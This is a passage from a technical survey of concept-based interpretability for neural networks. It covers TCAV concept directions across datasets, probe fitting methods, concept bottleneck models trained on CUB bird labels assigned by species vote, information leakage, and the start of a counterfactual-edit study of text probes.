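The text gives the average similarity as 0.078, while a table gives the mean as 0.087. The full list of 32 values has a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the figure in the text is the median. A cosine of 0.0875 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. The most similar pair, for "ceiling", reached only 0.267.

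Yet each direction worked well for detecting its concept in its own collection. The mean area under the curve was 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. For "sofa", the areas were 95.9% and 91.2%, but the two directions had a cosine similarity of -0.009.

The directions are slightly related. The cosine similarity of two random directions in this 512-activation layer has a standard deviation of about 0.044. Fourteen of the 32 values are more than twice that, and chance would give about one. But the similarity is small, which matters for TCAV. The network is linear after this layer, so every TCAV score is 0 or 1. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, two concept directions 85 degrees apart would get opposite scores 47% of the time.

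Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ in their distributions, for example in their base rates. But the base rate of the concept itself cannot be the whole explanation. Chairs appear at similar rates in ADE20k (16.7% of photographs) and Pascal (13.5%), yet the two "chair" directions have a similarity of only 0.034.

The object's surroundings may matter more. The researchers found that ADE20k's bedroom photographs usually show the whole room, while Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed. Suppose a layer has three activations, which respond to beds, to the rest of a furnished room, and to people or animals. The "bed" direction might be $(1, 3, 0)$ in ADE20k and $(1, 0, 3)$ in Pascal. Both directions include the bed activation, but their cosine similarity is $1/10$. If the bedroom output has the gradient $(1, 1, -1)$, the derivative is $1 + 3 = 4$ along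 the first direction and $1 - 3 = -2$ along the second. "Bed" then scores 1 for bedrooms with ADE20k and 0 with Pascal, although the network is the same.

Some of the low similarity could be noise from the fitting. Wenkmann and Garreau distinguish noise from randomly drawn counterexamples from dependence on the dataset, and only the noise shrinks as counterexamples are added. A split-half check like the one in *From Stories to Features* would separate the two. If two halves of ADE20k gave "sofa" directions with a similarity of 0.9, the near-zero similarity to Pascal would be due to the photographs. If their similarity were only 0.2, noise would account for much of the low similarity to Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues report neither this baseline nor how well the ADE20k direction recognises sofas in Pascal. The second matters because cosine similarity gives full weight to activations that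 hardly vary.

They advise choosing a collection that resembles the network's training data. They measured the resemblance by resetting the network's last layer and retraining it on each collection to reproduce the network's own answers. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the answers with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. The original last layer produces every answer from the same activations, so the shortfall comes from the photographs. ADE20k's closer match is a good reason to prefer its explanations for this network. But a close match doesn't isolate the concept, because a collection that resembles the training data will also show beds mostly in bedrooms if the training photographs do.

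### Concepts harder to learn than scenes

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilets and bathtubs suggests that the network first recognises these objects and then infers the room. That would be odd if toilets were harder to recognise than bathrooms. To compare the two, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the activations of an image network and measured its average precision, which is high when the photographs the classifier is most confident about show the concept. They normalised this figure as if every concept appeared in one photograph in 365, to make it comparable with the figure for scenes.

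The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. In a collection of bird photographs, the gap was wider, with 2.3% for the birds' features and 65.9% for the species. For ten randomly chosen scenes, the researchers also looked at the five concepts that another explanation method ranked most important. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

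These low figures are compatible with areas under the curve of around 90%. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the sofas and wrongly flags 10% of the other photographs. If one photograph in 365 shows a sofa, only about 2% of the flagged photographs show one.

The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because their figures come from a network trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier, sometimes trained on little more than ten positive examples. A network could also combine several unreliable signs, such as a possible toilet and a possible bathtub, into a reliable judgement that the room is a bathroom. A concept that is hard to learn may therefore still contribute to the network's answer, but a direction that mostly flags the wrong photographs is poor evidence that it does.

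The researchers recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain. They call this condition necessary but not sufficient, since the network may not use a concept that meets it.

### Directions fitted to false positives

An easily learned concept can still have a misleading direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this by fitting classifiers to false positives, images mistaken for ones containing the object. They took the objects from Broden and the activations from a late layer of ResNet50, a larger image network. These classifiers reached 74% accuracy, 24 percentage points above guessing, while ordinary ones reached 81%, a gain of 31 points. The false positives suggest what the classifiers learned, since those for "car" showed roads and buildings, and those for "building" showed sky. Those for "dog" suggested features of living animals in general,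 which is less of a problem because dogs do have features such as fur and legs.

The mean cosine similarity of 0.62 between the ordinary and the false-positive directions is weaker evidence than the accuracy. The false positives lie on the ordinary classifier's positive side by definition, and both classifiers use the same counterexamples, so even a random direction would resemble the direction fitted to its own false positives. If the activations were independent with equal variance, and there were 50 pictures on each side, the difference of means would typically give a similarity of about 0.8 in a layer with ten activations and about 0.37 in a layer with a hundred. The accuracy does not have this problem, because a random direction's false positives would not help find horses in new photographs.

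The researchers also subtracted from each ordinary direction the part that it shares with its false-positive direction:

$$v_{\text{cured}} = v_{\text{clf}} - (v_{\text{fp}} \cdot v_{\text{clf}})\, v_{\text{fp}}$$

where $v_{\text{clf}}$ and $v_{\text{fp}}$ are the two directions, scaled to length one. They then generated artificial images that activate each direction strongly. The images for the ordinary "car" direction contained vegetation and stretches of road, which were much less prominent after the subtraction. But if the false positives for "dog" are mostly other animals, the subtraction will remove some of the dog as well.

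### Measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a direction aligned if it captures the intended concept, and they propose three measures to use alongside accuracy. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test photographs whose backgrounds the researchers have replaced with random pictures. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little a change that leaves the object in place, such as flipping the picture, moves the activations along the direction:

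$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\|\Delta z_i\|}$$

where $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the activations for photograph $i$, $v$ the direction and $N$ the number of photographs.

The study compared several kinds of probe. A segmentation probe learns from the outlines to detect whether the object is at each position. A mixed probe averages the segmentation probe's direction with the ordinary probe's. Each kind also has a position-free version, which gives a visual pattern the same weight wherever it occurs in the picture. The table gives results with 50 examples per side.

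| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Ordinary classifier, position-free | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Difference of means, position-free | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 |
| Segmentation probe | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Segmentation probe, position-free | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
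| Mixed probe, position-free | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

The position-free mixed probe looks like the best compromise because it ties for the highest accuracy and is only slightly worse on the other two measures. Ignoring position helps partly by removing a shortcut. Ordinary "building" probes often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps detecting sky there. Segmentation probes need outlines, so they can't be used for a concept such as "greyscale", and they tend to favour textures, such as shiny metal for cars.

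No probe did well on hard accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because a horse pasted into a random scene is unlike anything in the network's training data. *Decodability Is Not Validity* describes a cleaner test, which changes one nuisance attribute and holds the concept fixed.

Robustness scores are harder to interpret. All the probes scored between 0.90 and 1.00, but a random direction that captures no concept would score about 0.997. This is because the layer has about 100,000 activations, and in a space that large, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to any given change.

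Some conclusions held despite poor alignment. The researchers computed TCAV scores for "dog" across ResNet50's 1,000 classes, which include more than a hundred dog breeds. With every kind of probe, a step towards "dog" raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. At several other late layers, the breeds did not stand out clearly. An analyst can probably trust a direction like this to separate dogs from furniture, but would need a better direction to tell whether a class depends on the dog or on the lawn.

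### How the fitting can turn a direction

Even with perfect examples, a classifier's direction can fail to represent the concept. Training finds the weights that best separate pictures with dogs from pictures without them, and these can differ from how the activations change when a dog is added to a picture, which is what the analyst wants to know.

Suppose one activation responds to dogs and to brightness, and another responds to brightness alone. Adding a dog to a picture raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the true direction is $(1, 0)$. Within each set of pictures, let both activations have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, because brightness affects both. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to $(1, -0.5)$. It subtracts half of the second activation to cancel some of the effect of brightness, which makes dogs easier to detect. Moving along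 the classifier's direction therefore lowers the second activation, although adding a dog does not. For a class output that depends only on brightness, with gradient $(0, 1)$, the derivative along this direction is $-0.5$. "Dog" scores 0, which wrongly suggests that dogs count against the class when they have no effect on it.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, prove that this happens for both logistic regression and support vector machines. They also show that the units matter. If one activation is on a scale a thousand times larger, the effect of the concept on it is a thousand times larger too, but the weight that logistic regression gives it is a thousand times smaller. As a remedy, they reverse the regression and predict the activations from the concept label:

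$$v = \frac{\text{Cov}(a, t)}{\text{Var}(t)} = \bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}$$

where $a$ stands for the activations and $t$ is 1 for concept examples and 0 for counterexamples. With yes-or-no labels, the result is simply the mean of the concept set, $\bar{a}^{+}$, minus the mean of the counterexamples, $\bar{a}^{-}$. In the dog example this gives $(1, 0)$, because brightness is the same on average in both sets.

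To test the remedy, they needed concepts whose true direction they knew. For example, they inserted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions and took the resulting change in activations as the true direction. The difference of means was closer to the true direction than a support vector machine's direction was at every convolutional layer of VGG16, another image network, but the support vector machine separated the pictures better.

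The difference also affected the network's behaviour after retraining. The researchers put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma photographs in the training data, and the network learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. When every test photograph had a timestamp, its accuracy was 28%. They then retrained it with a penalty for sensitivity along the "timestamp" direction. Accuracy on the timestamped photographs rose to 36% with the support vector machine's direction and to 69% with the difference of means. On photographs without timestamps, it stayed at 80% or more. In another network, ResNet50, the two results were much closer, at 68% and 71%.

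Other researchers have adopted the difference of means. *ConEx* uses it on the grounds that it withstands perturbations better than classifiers do. But the best method depends on the purpose. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of fitting directions in three image networks. A linear support vector machine was the best at separating concepts and at keeping the directions for different concepts apart, but removing the direction it found from the activations also affected predictions for pictures that lacked the concept.

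### How far better fitting can repair a poor concept set

Random labelling errors are the easiest fault to repair. Suppose a share $q$ of the concept set consists of pictures that belong among the counterexamples. The mean of the concept set becomes $(1-q)\bar{a}^{+} + q\,\bar{a}^{-}$, and the difference of means becomes

$$(1-q)(\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-})$$

It is shorter but points the same way. Pahde and colleagues found this with the timestamps. As they mislabelled more pictures, the classifiers' directions quickly got worse, while the difference of means stayed accurate. The argument fails if the errors are systematic. For example, if the pictures wrongly labelled "horse" all show cows, the direction turns towards cows.

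Features that regularly appear with the concept are a more serious problem. Pahde and colleagues' proof that noise does not affect the difference of means assumes that the noise is independent of the concept label. This may be true of brightness, but it is not true of grass in photographs of horses. The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, which may be why it had the lowest hard accuracy and segmentation scores in the comparison by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues.

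The next table extends the toy example. The first activation now responds to horses and the second to the nuisance attribute, which is either brightness or grass. The true direction is always $(1, 0)$. The two grass cases have no noise, and their classifier leaves the widest possible gap between the two sets.

| Examples | Difference of means | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness varies equally in both sets and affects both activations | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, -0.5)$ |
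| Grass in 99 of 100 horse pictures and 10 of 100 others | $(1, 0.89)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Grass in every horse picture and in no other | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |

Each method fixes a fault that the other does not, but neither helps in the last case, because nothing in the examples distinguishes the horse from the grass.

The choice of method may matter less than the choice of examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with the difference of means in two language models. The directions from the two methods had a mean cosine similarity of 0.99 and 0.98 for "compassion", and 0.94 and 0.80 for "honesty". The similarity was lowest where the positive and negative examples overlapped most. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, changing the photographs reduced the similarity to 0.09. The models and concepts are too different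 for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that an analyst with limited time should spend it on the examples.

A few well-chosen examples can change a classifier's direction substantially. If one of the horses in the last row of the table stands on a beach instead of on grass, the classifier's direction turns all the way to $(1, 0)$, while the difference of means moves only to $(1, 0.99)$. Real photographs are noisier, so one such example would not be enough. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers improved as the training set grew from 10 to 250 examples per side, while the difference of means did not. Ramaswamy and colleagues call for more varied collections with concept labels. Few such collections exist, so researchers mostly use Broden or CUB, a collection of bird photographs.

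## Bird features assigned to a whole species by majority vote

The photographs in CUB come with labels for features such as wing colour and beak shape. Researchers use these labels mostly to train concept bottleneck models. An analyst using TCAV looks for a concept in a network that is already trained, but a concept bottleneck model learns its concepts during training, so a poor concept label affects the network itself as well as the explanation.

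### Concepts first, then the class

To build such a model, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, take an ordinary network and resize one layer so that it has exactly one number per named concept. The network then has two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The part $g$ turns the photograph $x$ into a list of concept scores $\hat{c}$, such as 0.97 for "black wing" and 0.02 for "hooked beak". The part $f$ uses only those scores to produce the answer $\hat{y}$, here the species.

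The attraction is that a person can read and change the scores. If a radiologist sees that a "bone spur" the model reported is only an X-ray artefact, she can set its score to zero and check whether the model still predicts severe arthritis.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. In the independent version, $f$ learns from the concept labels. In the sequential version, it learns from the scores that $g$ produces. In the joint version, both parts learn together by minimising

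$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

where each $L$ measures prediction error and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. Joint training lets the species error shape the concept scores directly.

On CUB, the joint model got the species wrong for 19.9% of test photographs, against 24.0% for the independent model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. All the bottleneck models got only 3 to 3.5% of the concept labels wrong, so making a model inspectable seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly.

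### How the vote worked

CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 59 per species. Online workers who were not bird experts marked which of 312 features each photograph showed, and only one worker judged each feature in a given photograph. These labels are measured but rough, since one worker may call a belly red while another calls the same colour rufous, a reddish brown.

To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so that all photographs of a species have identical labels. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wing", every crow photograph gets it, and otherwise none does. They then dropped every feature that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112.

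Voting corrects careless mistakes well. If each worker errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 59 workers is practically never wrong. But the vote establishes what a species usually looks like, and the model needs labels for what a particular photograph shows. A close-up of a crow's head gets labels for the tail and legs. Where the sexes differ in colour, the less photographed sex gets the colours of the other. Koh and colleagues mention hidden parts and differences between sexes and ages as exceptions, but consider the approximation mostly true for CUB.

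The votes are based on observations, but the label for any single photograph is assumed, because the bird's class determines it, just as the emotion labels determined the face concept. Koh and colleagues also used knee X-rays, which have a separate set of labels for each image, but some of these labels are also assumed. Radiologists had assessed most of the signs only in participants whose arthritis had reached a certain grade in at least one knee. For everyone else, the researchers followed earlier work and entered zeros for those signs.

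### What the species labels add

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the species labels with the workers' original labels for the same 112 features. The two agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the 55% of pairs where the worker was most certain raised agreement to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker had seen a feature that the majority vote marked as absent for the whole species.

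Most of the 82% agreement comes from features that both sets of labels mark as absent. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) looked at photographs whose species label marks a feature as present. Across 17 features, the workers had marked the feature as present in only 57.5% of cases.

Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the features identify a species. They trained classifiers on the workers' labels alone, and the best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Concept bottleneck models trained on species labels exceed 70%, although they are supposed to predict species from the same 112 features.

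Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the centre of a range rather than a ceiling. Workers' mistakes lower the figure, and a network can exceed it by using shades of colour that a yes-or-no label discards. The species labels, by contrast, identify the bird almost perfectly, because each species has its own combination of them. The extra accuracy may therefore come from legitimate visual detail or from species information that has entered the scores in some other way.

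### Leakage past the scores and inside them

Researchers speak of information leakage when a model's representation of a concept carries information beyond the concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose separate measures for leaked information about the class and about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the class by the condition

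$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's representation of concept $i$, $C_i$ is its label and $Y$ is the class. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

This definition can miss leakage when feature labels are assigned by species. A "black wing" score that exactly reproduces these labels carries as much information about the species as the labels do, so the two sides are equal and the score counts as free of leakage, even if the network identified the species from the bird's head and never used the wing.

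Saralajew and colleagues looked for both kinds of route. They first used a simple linear classifier to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone. If the model does better than this classifier, it may be using information that its scores do not contain. They tested a joint bottleneck model and a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score.

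| Model | Training labels | Model's species accuracy | Accuracy from scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | species | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| CEM | species | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | per image | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| CEM | per image | 67.5% | 52.2% |

Some of the CEM's accuracy comes from information outside the scores that a user would inspect. A classifier given the CEM's internal lists recovered almost all of the CEM's accuracy, reaching 75.0% with species labels and 68.6% with per-image labels. In the joint bottleneck model, nearly all the species information is in the scores.

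To find out how this happens, the researchers limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They trained networks on the species labels, froze the scores, and measured how well a linear classifier could predict the species from them.

| Field of view for each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
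| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so even the largest patch shows only a small part of a bird that fills the frame. Most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore seems to come from outside a local patch. With 33-pixel patches, joint training recovered some of this information, raising species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

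Some of the lost accuracy was legitimate. A small patch cannot show the shape of a whole wing, and the narrower networks may differ from ResNet50 in other ways, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support. But that comparison mixes two kinds of training label, and when they trained the 33-pixel network on per-image labels, its scores supported only 25.2%. A score could also contain the right amount of information but be based on the wrong part of the bird.

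### Wing scores taken from the head

Each score in the 33-pixel network is the highest value over all patches, so the researchers could trace it to a single small patch. They measured the distance from the centre of that patch to the marked position of the relevant body part, and counted the score as correctly located if the distance was less than about 34 pixels. They tested only visible parts with a feature that the network had detected.

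| Part named by the concept | Correctly located, species labels | Correctly located, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species labels, the network often used the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail, because every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels. A patch that identifies the species therefore predicts all of them, and a bird's head is highly distinctive. With per-image labels, the head predicts wing features less reliably, so the network is more likely to learn to use the wing itself.

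The improvement was limited. In a stricter test, the researchers took pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a yellow belly and a yellow crown, and checked whether the score's patch lay closer to the correct part. It did in 51.9% of cases with species labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, where chance is 50%. Tails and legs were poorly located with both kinds of label.

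Blurring part of the photograph is a test that also works for networks without local patches. If a "black wing" score depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower it more than blurring a random area does. Saralajew and colleagues ran this test on two models trained on species labels. In the 33-pixel network, whose scores run from -1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. Most of this drop came from the head, where blurring lowered the feature scores by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for other parts.

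The CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034. But the model did respond to the missing part, since the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The small drop may partly reflect the scale, because the scores are probabilities, which change little near the top of their range. If the underlying value falls from 6 to 4, for example, the probability drops only from 0.998 to 0.982. The underlying value may therefore have changed more than the score suggests, but a user who sees only the probability would still be misled.

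Concept bottlenecks somewhat reduce errors caused by misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the pairings for testing. The joint and independent bottleneck models misidentified the species in 48% of test images, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. Many species on different backgrounds share a feature such as a black wing, so the background is a poor guide to that feature. But the bird's head stays in the image when the background changes, so this test can't reveal whether a wing score depends on the head.

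### When near-perfect accuracy is a warning

A model can get excellent concept accuracy on CUB by recognising the species and looking up its 112 labels. Suppose it recognises 80% of the birds and mistakes the others for species that share 85% of their labels. Its concept accuracy is then

$$0.80 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 0.85 = 0.97$$

Koh and colleagues' joint model had a species accuracy of 80.1% and a concept accuracy of 96.9%. Because every bird of a species is assigned the same features, a model could reach a similar concept accuracy by identifying the species and inferring its features. The 96.9% is therefore no evidence that the joint model detects the features themselves, though it doesn't prove that the model infers them from the species.

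According to Saralajew and colleagues, a model that reported exactly what the workers saw in each photograph would match the species labels only 82% of the time. They argue that a model can reach a much higher accuracy only by predicting typical features from signs of the species.

The argument depends on how reliable the workers were. Let $a$ be the share of species labels that are true of the photograph, and let workers err at random on a share $e$ of the pairs. The two sets of labels then agree at the rate

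$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If workers err on 10% of pairs, an agreement of 82% implies that 90% of the species labels are true, and a perfect observer would score 90%. A perfect observer would reach 97% only if the workers erred on about 16% of pairs, which is high but not unreasonable for people choosing between similar colors such as red and rufous. High concept accuracy is therefore a reason to test the model on birds whose features differ from those of their species.

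Bader and colleagues used an image generator to build SUB, a benchmark of 38,400 pictures of 33 bird species, each with one feature replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People chose the new feature correctly 94.0% of the time. The independent bottleneck model detected it in 40.8% of the pictures and the joint one in 34.3%, although both had a concept accuracy of about 97% on ordinary photographs. The best model, a concept embedding model (CEM), reached 45.7%.

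Bader and colleagues stress that all these figures are below the 50% expected from coin flips. That comparison rather favors coin flips, since most features are absent from most birds and a cautious model will usually answer no. One of the models found almost none of the new features, never reported an old one, and still had a concept accuracy of 79.4% on ordinary photographs. The replaced features are more informative, because the independent model still reported the old feature in 48.4% of the pictures and the joint model in 46.0%. For one blue jay with a yellow crown, a bottleneck model listed exactly the features of an ordinary blue jay.

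Unlike in the earlier cases, the concept scores agree with the labels, so no surprising result prompts anyone to check whether the labels describe the photographs.

### What happens when a person corrects a score

Male red-winged blackbirds are black and females are brown. Suppose most of the photographs show males, so the vote assigns "black wing" to the whole species. Let $b$ be the "black wing" score, and suppose the model chooses the blackbird over a brown sparrow whenever $4b - 2$ is positive. When the model is shown a female, it identifies the species from her head and sets $b = 1$, which gives a result of 2 and the right answer. A user then sees that the wing is brown and sets $b = 0$. The result falls to $-2$, and the model switches its answer to the sparrow. The user's correction was accurate, but it made the prediction wrong because the model had learned to use the score as a sign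 of the species.

The usual experiments cannot reveal this problem, because no person looks at the photographs. Koh and colleagues simulated the corrections by replacing predicted scores with the species labels, which would leave the female blackbird's score at 1. They accounted for hidden parts, but they call their results optimistic because they assumed that experts make no errors and that birds within a species are identical.

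*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) reports a species accuracy of 99.8% when every concept is corrected with this procedure. But anyone who supplies all 112 concept labels for a species has in effect told the model which species it is.

Corrections are more convincing on the X-rays, where each image has its own labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues also trained a model that gave the concepts very little weight. Its concept scores matched the signs poorly, and replacing them all with the true values slightly increased its error. Saralajew and colleagues expect similar problems on CUB when people correct scores by looking at the bird, but did not test corrections.

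### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model restricted to labelled concepts will do badly at recognising reptiles if nobody has labelled scales. Doctors also give partial explanations, and an accurate model that is partly explained may be more useful than an inaccurate one that is fully explained.

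To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model restricted to them identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, which added 500 unnamed activations, reached 73.3% and predicted the 22 concepts about as well as the restricted model. The hybrid also learned to make good use of corrections, because during training it had to predict the species with all 22 scores set to their labels and so could not ignore them.

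The hybrid used the named concepts in much the same way as the restricted model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, nearly as many as two training runs of the restricted model (4.45). Without the special training, the overlap was 2.01.

So leakage need not prevent corrections from working. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it benign if the extra information makes up for the missing concepts and the information about each named concept stays in a known part of the representation. The second condition concerns only where the information is inside the network, so a "black wing" score based on the bird's head in the photograph could satisfy it. The experiments would not expose such a score, because they use species-level labels for both training and corrections.

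*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) takes the stricter view that a model should predict a concept only from the region where the concept appears. Other regions don't affect whether the concept is present, so a model that uses them may be relying on a coincidence in the data. This seems right for wing colour, but less so for a feature such as body shape, which isn't confined to a small region.

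Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but ask researchers to find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. They count CUB as incomplete, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga describes the full set of 112 concepts as complete. Both are right about the labels they use, because the species labels identify the species and the workers' labels often don't. An unnamed channel like the hybrid's is easier to defend than a misleading score because it doesn't mislead the user about what the model detected, but it still helps to report how much of the accuracy depends on that channel.

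### Per-image labels are noisy too

Using the workers' original labels removes the lookup but restores the noise that the vote was meant to reduce. Saralajew and colleagues found photographs of only a bird's head where the worker had marked features of the body and tail. A joint bottleneck model trained on per-image labels agreed with those labels on 80.0% of new pairs, and with the species labels on 84.1%. The model may have averaged out the workers' errors or predicted features typical of the species.

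Per-image training did not solve the problem of altered birds either. In Bader and colleagues' test, the independent model reported the replaced feature in 26.4% of pictures with per-image training, down from 48.4% without it. But it also reported the new feature less often, in 32.8% of pictures instead of 40.8%, so part of the change may be a greater tendency to answer no.

Park and colleagues measured the effect of random errors by flipping a share of the concept labels before training.

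| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

Species accuracy fell sharply while concept accuracy still looked fairly high. The loss in concept accuracy was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model predicted these correctly only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. The affected concepts were often the ones that mattered most for telling species apart. Correcting every concept after training raised species accuracy only to 53.1%, because the part of the model that predicts species from concepts had also learned from the faulty labels.

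The first proposed remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for network settings at which small changes do little harm. With 20% of the labels flipped, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. The second is to correct the model's least certain scores. Ten such corrections brought accuracy to 85.1%, compared with 65.6% for ten chosen at random. Neither remedy helped much when 40% of the labels were wrong, and the two combined reached only 12.4%. The corrections again came from the species labels, so these gains may be smaller with real users.

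In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change how the model learns from each label. They point out that a correct label can become wrong during training, because researchers routinely crop the photographs and may cut off the part it describes. In their method, the model guesses each concept and learns from the label only if the guess differs from it. If the model gives the label a probability of $p$, the average adjustment is proportional to $(1-p)^2$ instead of the usual $1-p$.

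They prove that wrong labels then distort the adjustments less in absolute terms. But correct labels lose influence too, so the proof explains less than it seems to. If the model assigns a label a probability of 90%, the label's influence falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but if the probability is 10%, as it often will be for a wrong label, the influence falls only from 0.9 to 0.81.

The experiments are better evidence. Penaloza and colleagues flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, flipping more where the worker had been less certain. Species accuracy was then 79.3% with their method and 73.3% with the usual one, compared with 80.0% and 75.3% without the added noise.

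Random flips make the labels harder to learn and lower accuracy, because no pattern in the photographs predicts them. The errors that the vote introduced are systematic. When the vote gives every female blackbird a black wing, for example, a network that recognises the species can learn the error perfectly. A model that repeats such errors therefore scores higher when tested against the species labels. To detect them, researchers need test photographs whose labels describe the individual bird, preferably from several people who can also mark a part as not visible.

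## Text concepts with a known nuisance attribute

A nuisance attribute is a property that is distinct from a concept but often occurs with it. In a restaurant review, for example, the food is a nuisance attribute for the concept of good service. One feature of a text is easier to change than one feature of a bird, so a researcher who suspects that a score for good service also responds to the food can rewrite the remark about the food, leave the rest of the review alone, and see whether the score changes. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein did this for hundreds of probes trained on the activations of two language models.

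Accuracy cannot show whether a score depends only on the intended concept. For example, let $T$ be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and define $N$ the same way for the food. A threshold of 0.8 recovers $T$ perfectly from both the score $T$ and the score $T + 0.6N$, although the second also depends on the food.

| Review | $T$ | $T + 0.6N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1.6 |
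| Good service, bad food | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, so both have an area under the curve of 1. But changing "the soup was cold" to "the soup was delicious" leaves the first score unchanged and raises the second by 0.6. With any other positive coefficient on $N$ below 1, the second score would still have an area under the curve of 1 and would still rise after this edit.

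### How the experiment worked

Klein used four settings. In restaurant reviews, the concept was the opinion of the service and the nuisance attribute was the opinion of the food. In short biographies, the concept was occupation (surgeon or nurse) and the nuisance attribute was the person's gender. The other two settings used short product reviews, with a negative opinion as the concept. The nuisance attribute was negation ("not", "never") in one and first-person wording ("I", "my") in the other.

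Crowd workers had already written edits for the restaurant reviews. For the other texts, Klein used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to make narrow changes. It swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies. In the product reviews, it might replace "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation, or "Would recommend" with "I would recommend" to add the first person.

Two language models then compared the versions of each text without being told which one was the edit or what should have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the concept was the same, the text was still fluent, and its meaning had not changed in any other major way. They accepted 41% of the restaurant edits, 93% of the biographies, 58% of the negation edits and 68% of the first-person edits. Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, because any change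 in wording may move a score slightly.

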